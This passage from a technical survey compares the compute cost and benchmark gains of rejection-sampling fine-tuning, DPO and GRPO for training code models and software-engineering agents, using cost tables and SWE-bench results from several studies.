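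In the worked example, RFT keeps one program per prompt and would need about 18 passes to use as many operations as GRPO. If half of the programs passed and RFT kept every one, it would reach GRPO's total in fewer than three passes. Capping the number of programs per prompt therefore limits computation as well as the influence of easy prompts. DPO would match GRPO's total after nearly nine passes, and Liu and colleagues trained for eight passes over their SQL pairs.

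### Measured GPU-hours

Claims that RL needs many times more compute than simpler methods are often based on early systems. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained a chat model with 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples. PPO took 730 A100-hours, while three methods without an RL loop took between 27.5 and 65.

The one of them that used the least GPU time resembled RFT in training only on responses that a reward model scored above a threshold. GPT-4 rated its answers 6.05 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.45 for the model before this training and 7.02 for PPO. The method that took 65 hours included each response's reward score in the training prompt, so that users could later ask for a high-scoring answer. It scored 7.06, about the same as PPO, using about an eleventh of the GPU time.

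However, Hu and colleagues had not optimised their PPO system. Its four models ran on 12 machines that often had to wait for one another, and the team had applied only one technique to speed up sampling. Part of the elevenfold difference between 730 and 65 hours is therefore due to their unoptimised 2023 software.

In recent figures, simpler methods still use less compute, though by varying amounts. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports training times for information-extraction tasks. Three passes took about 11 hours with SFT and 33 hours with DPO on one H100, and about 80 hours with GRPO on two to four H100s (160 to 320 GPU-hours). DPO took three times as long as SFT, which is close to the ratio expected from the operation count, since DPO processes two responses per example with two models.

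DPO on long trajectories can require a lot of compute as well. For the agents in *R2V Agent* (2026), SFT on recorded trajectories took 2 to 3 GPU-hours, and sampling and scoring candidates took 4 to 7. DPO then took 48 to 64 GPU-hours (12 to 16 hours on four H100s).

RL on code is also starting to need less compute. *Option-GRPO* (2026) has a default budget of 636 H100-hours for teaching a 32-billion-parameter model to use one unfamiliar software library. Its variant of GRPO reached 54.1% pass@1 in about 224 H100-hours, compared with 52.7% for ordinary GRPO with the full number of training steps. *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) introduces another variant, which reached 90% of GRPO's final HumanEval+ score 3.4 times as fast with a small code model. An RFT or DPO recipe that uses much less compute than standard GRPO may save less compared with these variants.

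### Cost per point gained

The most detailed cost figures for code models come from *SERA* (Soft-Verified Efficient Repository Agents), by the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained Qwen3-32B with SFT alone on trajectories from a stronger model, GLM-4.5-Air, and ran no tests to select them. *SERA* compares the cost with that of SkyRL-Agent, which took 4,601 H100-hours, and DeepSWE, which took 9,180. Other teams trained both agents with RL from the same starting model.

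The table assumes 2 dollars per H100-hour. Points are percentage points on SWE-bench Verified above the starting model's 24.4%.

| | Cost in dollars | Points gained | Dollars per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SERA*, 400 trajectories | 75 | 9.1 | 8 |
| *SERA*, 1,500 trajectories | 280 | 14.5 | 19 |
| *SERA*, 7,400 trajectories | 1,382 | 19.6 | 71 |
| *SERA*, 16,000 trajectories | 2,987 | 22.2 | 135 |
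| SkyRL-Agent (RL) | 9,202 | 15.0 | 613 |
| DeepSWE (RL) | 18,360 | 17.8 | 1,031 |

The average cost per point doesn't show how quickly returns diminish. Going from 7,400 to 16,000 trajectories cost 1,605 dollars and added 2.6 points, or about 617 dollars per point, as much as SkyRL-Agent's average. Comparing costs at the same score avoids this problem. *SERA* estimates from a curve fitted to its results that SFT reaches SkyRL-Agent's score for 352 dollars, 26 times less than RL.

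However, that is the cost of imitating a stronger model, and it excludes the cost of training the stronger model. SkyRL-Agent and DeepSWE learned from their own attempts, as a model trained with RFT would, so the comparison doesn't show that RFT is 26 times cheaper than RL. Imitation is also unavailable to a developer whose model is already the strongest available, because there is no stronger model to imitate.

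The SWE-Gym audit provides a rough estimate for GRPO on software tasks. Zhang and colleagues used 168 to 401 GPU-hours per training run, and the runs gained 3.0 to 5.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is somewhere between 30 and 130 GPU-hours per point. Auditing the tests cost at least $1.30 per task, or about $2,600 for all 2,001 tasks. This may well exceed the cost of a single training run, but later runs can reuse the corrected tasks.

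RFT and GRPO can be compared directly only on Chaudhry's counting problems. On the mixed prompts, one GRPO run took 9.0 H100-hours and gained 11.5 points, or 0.8 hours per point. One RFT run took 2.3 hours and gained 2.3 points, or 1.0 hours per point, excluding sampling and tuning. RFT used less compute per run but more per point, and its gain was small enough to be noise. On the other two sets, RFT scored below the starting model, so there is no gain from which to calculate hours per point.

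The debugging study by Zhan and colleagues reports sample counts for DPO on code but no GPU-hours. With the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO used about 3,400 samples per point gained, DPO about 5,600 and RFT about 18,000. GRPO trained on all of its samples, so its advantage in GPU-hours would be smaller and could disappear.

A fairer test would give every method the same number of GPU-hours, including sampling and tuning. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) does this for variants of RL on software tasks, giving each 48 H100-hours of training. No comparable test of RFT, DPO and GRPO on code seems to exist.

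## Software-engineering agents

A model writes a contest program in a single response, but a software agent works in steps. It runs a command or edits a file, reads the output and chooses its next action, repeating this until it submits a patch. The resulting trajectory can contain dozens of tool calls and more than 100,000 tokens. RFT and DPO still work on trajectories, but the tests check only the final patch, so a single result has to serve as feedback for every step.

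Most studies measure agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, checked by hand by engineers, from 12 Python projects. One percentage point is therefore five issues. The strongest models solved about 90% of the issues by September 2026, according to figures in *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026). Most models in training studies are smaller and score much lower.

### One verdict for many steps

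Let $a_h$ be the agent's action at step $h$, and $s_h$ everything it has read and written before that step. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ with $H$ steps is then

$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)$$

Tool outputs are part of $s_h$, but the model did not write them, so trainers leave them out of the loss.

Successful trajectories are often rare at the start of training. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025), a 72-billion-parameter model made ten attempts at each of 7,249 tasks, and only 6,548 attempts (9%) passed. RFT would discard the other 91%, although each attempt takes far more computation than generating a short program.

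Failed trajectories also contain useful work. An agent may find the right file, reproduce the bug and then make one bad edit. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) examined 20 trajectories by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed ones were mistakes. Successful trajectories contain mistakes too, and RFT trains the model to repeat them.

### Keeping the good steps of failed runs

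Slinko and colleagues, who work at JetBrains, use a critic model to separate the good steps from the bad ones. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories from SWE-smith, a public collection, to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to imitate a stronger agent. Claude 4 Sonnet then labelled every step as good, unnecessary or harmful, without knowing whether the final patch had passed. The loss for a trajectory is

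$$-\sum_{h} w_h \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)$$

where $w_h$ is 0 for a harmful step in a failed trajectory and 1 for every other step.

Step Rejection Fine-Tuning (SRFT) keeps harmful steps in the text that the model reads but does not train the model to write them. Suppose an agent edits the wrong file, sees a test fail, undoes the edit and finds the right file, but later submits an incomplete fix. RFT discards the whole attempt, whereas SRFT still trains the model on the recovery, but not on the wrong edit.

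| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | At least one of seven tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.0% | not reported |
| All 10,000 trajectories | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| RFT: 5,000 successful ones | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| SRFT: all 10,000, harmful steps masked | 32.2% | 45.8% |

Dropping the failed trajectories (RFT) raised the score by 2.4 points, while keeping them but masking their harmful steps (SRFT) raised it by 3.7. The difference of 1.3 points has a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3. SRFT made the model more consistent but did not increase the number of issues it could solve in seven tries.

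Retraining with a different random seed changed a model's score by 1.1 points on average, nearly as much as SRFT's lead. The team therefore repeated the training on failed trajectories alone. Three models trained without masking averaged 28.5%, and two trained with masking averaged 29.7%. Masking therefore seems to help by about a point.

Training on failed trajectories alone raised the score from 7.0% to 28.5%, almost as much as training on successful ones. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from imitating the stronger agent, and relatively little from using tests to select trajectories. *SERA* supports this, since it selected its training trajectories without running any tests.

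On 444 human-labelled steps, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not. Also masking the steps it flagged in successful trajectories lowered the score to 29.4%, below RFT. A better critic might increase the gain, though labelling 5,000 trajectories already cost $660. Another option is to use more successful trajectories. SWE-smith has nearly 10,000, and the study did not test RFT on all of them.

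### Preference pairs of whole trajectories

DPO can train an agent on pairs of successful and failed trajectories for the same issue, using the same loss as for single programs. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, were concerned that DPO makes a model's attempts too similar. This matters for agents because developers often run an agent several times on an issue and submit the most promising patch.

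Their method, EntroPO, adds an entropy bonus to the objective behind DPO, which favours policies that spread their probability over more trajectories. If $\gamma$ is the weight of the KL penalty, $\lambda$ the weight of the entropy bonus and $\zeta = \gamma + \lambda$, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau \mid x)^{\gamma/\zeta}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,\tau)}{\zeta}\right)$$

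With $\lambda = 0$, this is DPO's formula with $\beta = \gamma$. For a successful trajectory $\tau^+$ and a failed one $\tau^-$, the same derivation as for DPO gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\zeta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(\tau^- \mid x)} - \gamma\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Yu and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0.11$, so the exponent $\gamma/\zeta$ is 0.91. Suppose the reference model is nine times as likely to produce one successful trajectory as another. DPO's ideal policy keeps that ratio at 9, while EntroPO's lowers it to 7.4. The effect is much larger for long trajectories, because their log-probabilities can differ by a lot. If they differ by 50, EntroPO's ideal policy divides the ratio by about 94.

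The change also makes training concentrate on successes that the model would rarely produce. At the start of DPO, every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. With EntroPO, the weight is 0.73 if the successful trajectory's log-probability is 100 lower than the failed one's, and 0.27 if it is 100 higher.

The exponent makes the probabilities of failed trajectories more equal as well as those of successful ones, much as a sampling temperature of 1.1 would, although the paper describes it as promoting diversity specifically among correct solutions. The reward, not the exponent, favours the successful trajectories. Raising the sampling temperature alone did not improve a model trained with ordinary KTO, and temperatures above 0.9 made it worse.

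Training began with supervised fine-tuning of each model on successful trajectories from a stronger model, GLM-4.5. The fine-tuned model and GLM-4.5 then attempted a second set of tasks, and their attempts were labelled using the tests and used to train the model with EntroPO. EntroPO also has a KTO version, which needs less memory because it processes one trajectory at a time. The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified. The last column gives scores when the model made 16 attempts and a selection system picked one.

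| | Start | SFT | EntroPO, DPO version | EntroPO, KTO version | KTO version, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.1% | 7.0% | 10.5% | 10.1% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.7% | 43.8% | 49.8% | 51.6% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% | 53.5% | 58.7% |

Both versions beat SFT with every model, by 1.0 to 7.8 points. The preference pairs may not account for the whole gain, because the second stage also added new tasks and more of GLM-4.5's trajectories. More SFT on the successful trajectories might have produced part of it, but the study did not include that comparison.

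The comparison with ordinary DPO and KTO is a fairer test of the entropy term. EntroPO outperformed both with Qwen3-Coder-30B, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. The average similarity between trajectories for the same issue, where 1 means identical in direction, also fell from 0.91 to 0.86 with EntroPO's DPO version. But this measurement used Qwen3-4B, which solves only about one issue in twenty, so it mostly reflects diversity among failed attempts.

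The best-of-16 scores may be slightly inflated because the team chose its selection rule partly from what it had observed on the same benchmarks. After filtering out weak candidates, the system picks the longest trajectory on SWE-bench Verified and the shortest on the related SWE-bench Lite. On Lite, picking the shortest gave 49.2%, compared with 47.1% for a random pick.

### RFT as preparation for reinforcement learning

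Golubev and colleagues trained their model first with RFT and then with RL, without a stronger model to imitate. The starting model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, failed mostly because it wrote badly formatted commands. They ran SFT on its 6,548 successful trajectories, masking every step that had triggered a formatting error. This resembles SRFT, except that the environment's error messages replace the critic.

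The second phase used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with ten attempts per task. A passing patch earned a reward of 1, minus a penalty if the agent took too many steps. When progress slowed, the team doubled the maximum number of steps and the context length, and removed tasks that were too easy or that the model had never solved.

| | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | SWE-bench Verified, pass@10 | Newer tasks (May), pass@1 | Newer tasks (June), pass@1 |
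|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| RFT | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| First RL stage | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| Second RL stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

RFT added 9.1 points and RL another 18.5. RL used fresh samples in more than 100 rounds, while RFT had a single round, so these figures do not show how far repeated RFT could have gone. The second RL stage brought no clear gain on the newer tasks. Its gain on SWE-bench Verified may come partly from the final model being tested with twice as much context as the earlier ones. Pass@10 rose in every phase, so the narrowing that Strozzi observed with small programs did not appear here, at least within ten tries.

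A model that never succeeds can't start by training on its own trajectories. In *CODESCOUT*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find the code that an issue affects, but not to fix the issue. They trained models with 4 and 14 billion parameters by RL alone. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored close to zero, so they first trained it by RFT on about 4,000 perfect trajectories from the RL-trained 14B model, and then by RL.

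When an agent runs out of steps, RFT discards the trajectory as a failure, so it never penalises the agent for getting stuck in a loop. Some RL systems also leave these trajectories out, to reduce noise in the rewards. Golubev and colleagues warn that this can make loops more common. In the RL runs in *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), leaving them out made training collapse. About 20% of early attempts hit a limit, but 24.3% of those had already fixed the issue. The team solved the problem by submitting the unfinished patch automatically and giving it half the usual reward if it passed. DPO could also penalise loops, by using trajectories that run out of steps as the rejected examples.

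### Training on states the model reaches itself

A small model that imitates a stronger one learns what to do in the situations the stronger model encounters, but its own mistakes lead to situations the training data doesn't cover. This mismatch is called covariate shift. If the small model makes a mistake in 1% of steps, 39% of its 50-step trajectories will contain at least one, and each mistake makes the next more likely. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

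RFT on the model's own trajectories partly avoids the mismatch, but successful trajectories seldom show how to recover from a serious mistake. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, adapted an older method from robotics and control, DAgger (dataset aggregation), which works as follows:

1. At each step of a task, a random draw decides whether the model in training (the student) or a stronger model (the teacher) acts.
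2. Whichever model acts, the teacher also writes down what it would do at that point.
3. The student trains on the teacher's actions with the ordinary SFT loss.
4. In later rounds the student acts more often, so the data move towards situations that it reaches on its own.

In a second version, the student starts each task and the teacher takes over partway through. The researchers compared both versions with SFT on successful teacher trajectories, GRPO and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student acts throughout and learns to match the teacher's probability for every token, as in the second phase of *Self-Distillation Zero*. DAgger needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a model whose probabilities are unavailable.

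The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B. The scores cover 466 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, because the environments for the rest failed to build.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on successful teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
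| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat SFT by 4.4 and 6.4 points with the same teacher, so the source of the training situations mattered. Li and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they let the 4B student work alone and computed the KL divergence between its predictions and the teacher's. With SFT, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.13 as training continued, whereas with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The drawback of DAgger is that the teacher has to respond at every step, including those where the student acts.

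GRPO's poor result is weak evidence about RL in general. The GRPO run used 293 training tasks instead of 2,338 and started from models that had not gone through RFT. The 4B model submitted a patch for 52% of issues before training and 53% after GRPO, compared with 98% after SFT. Many of the attempts during GRPO probably received no reward because the agent never finished, a problem that an RFT phase solves.

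### Gains from a teacher and gains from the model's own feedback

Many successful recipes combine imitation of a stronger model with feedback on the model's own attempts. The table gives gains on SWE-bench Verified in percentage points, and separates the effects of the two where the studies make this possible.

| | Starting score | Teacher's trajectories | Own trajectories | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
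| Slinko and colleagues, 32B, SRFT | 7.0% | 25.2 | – | – |
| Golubev and colleagues, 72B, RFT then RL | 11.4% | – | 27.6 | – |
| Li and colleagues, 8B, GRPO | 7.7% | – | 0.5 | – |
| Li and colleagues, 8B, DAgger | 7.7% | – | – | 22.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, 30B, SFT then KTO version | 37.7% | 6.1 | – | 7.8 more |
| Song and colleagues, 32B, SFT then RL | 6.2% | 51.6 | 3.6 more | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 9B, RFT then RL | 43.8% | – | – | 33.7 |

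Comparisons between rows are rough, because scores depend heavily on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. For example, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 37.7% in the tests by Yu and colleagues but 51.6% in the figures that Song and colleagues quote. The order of training also matters, because whichever stage comes first produces the easy gains, such as those from learning to format commands and submit a patch.

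SWE-Master, by Song and colleagues, is the clearest case of a large gain from teachers followed by a small one from RL. SFT on successful trajectories from two strong models brought Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to 57.8%, and RL then raised it to 61.4%. RL also raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 27.6% to 33.4%.

RL's benefit nearly disappeared when the 32B model made eight attempts and another model chose among them, with a score of 70.2% before RL and 70.8% after. RL seems to have made the first attempt more reliable without adding much to what the model could solve in eight.

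In *SWE-Master*, removing tasks that the teachers always or never solved raised the SFT score from 54.2% to 57.8%, the same gain as from RL. Tasks that they never solved have no successful trajectories to copy, so the benefit must have come from dropping the easiest tasks. Chaudhry found no such benefit from curation on counting problems. Each 3.6-point gain in *SWE-Master* amounts to 18 issues, and Slinko and colleagues saw the same model's score differ by up to 4.8 points between two test runs, so either gain could be partly noise.

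*Marathoner* (September 2026) applies the same sequence to much longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues built tasks from large code changes on GitHub and had Kimi K3, a much stronger model, attempt them in three harnesses. RFT on 40,820 successful trajectories, followed by GRPO, raised Qwen3.5-9B from 43.8% to 77.5%. The paper gives no score after RFT alone, so it is unclear how much GRPO contributed.

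Imitation closed much more of the gap between the model's starting score and Kimi K3's on ordinary issues than on very long tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the trained model closed 79% of that gap. On SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 projects that can take an agent hours, it rose from 0% to 8.2%, which is 23% of the way to Kimi K3's 35.9%.

RL can also improve a model that is already strong. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, October 2026) describes how Surge AI trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, by RL alone. The training used 1,700 expert-written tasks, LoRA and a single pass over the data. The model's score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new software features. On SWE-Marathon, it went from solving one of 20 projects to solving five. No teacher supplied trajectories, so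 these gains came from feedback on the model's own attempts, along with the experts' work on the tasks and tests.

The reward was the share of requested checks that the patch passed, or zero if the patch broke anything that had worked before. A patch that passed 3 of 12 checks and broke nothing earned 0.25. Partial credit suits a strong model, whose failed patches are often nearly correct. On DeepSWE, the starting model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature.

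Partial scores like these could also give DPO pairs from issues that the model never solves, but Mehta and colleagues did not test this.
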